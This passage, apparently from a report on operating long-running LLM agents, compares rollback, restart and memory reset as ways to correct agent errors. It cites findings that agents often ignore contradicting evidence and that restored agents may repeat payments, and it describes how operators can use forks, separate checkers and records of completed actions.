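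These are judgements, because nobody restored the runs to test them. Rollback might have helped with some of the faulty plans. As Akewar and Ranjan point out, a restored agent works out its steps again rather than replaying them, and it may choose differently. Another attempt might therefore produce a good plan if the agent chose the bad one by chance, but not if the owner's instructions were wrong. Operators can find out by forking the run several times from just before the fault. If the fault returns in nearly every fork, they need to change the instructions, the model or the scaffold. If it returns in only a few, rollback should work.

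Rollback can also cause new damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. If the shop agent pays North on Tuesday and the operator restores Monday's checkpoint, the agent has no record of the payment and may send it again. Before the agent resumes, the operator should add a list of completed payments, orders and messages to the restored state.

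Restarting an agent clears errors from its notes, however old they are, but throws away everything useful it has learned. The evidence for restarting in response to early warnings is mixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, which cut token use by 14.6 to 20.4% by restarting runs that looked likely to fail. It ignores alarms during the first 20 steps and uses intermediate test results, which may be why it works better than the early monitors. Lee's larger estimate, for restarting tool-using agents late in a task, has not been tested.

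A memory reset takes less effort than a restart, and it works if the error exists only in the memory that the operator clears. It can backfire if the error has also changed the agent's environment, as Pakhomov and colleagues found when they rewrote agents' histories. Resetting one file may also achieve little if the agent keeps copies of the same belief elsewhere, a danger Tallam raised about restoring an agent's description of itself.

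Agents rarely make these corrections unaided. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 34 runs, they tried to respond, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back.

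According to the same study, a separate checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. Comparing the agents' beliefs with the actual state of their environment could have caught it in 41. An operator who finds a wrong order in the shop should therefore check the supplier account first and cancel the order if possible. The operator should then record both the mistake and the cancellation in the notes before clearing the context. Otherwise, the agent will start the next morning with no record of why a refund is on its way.
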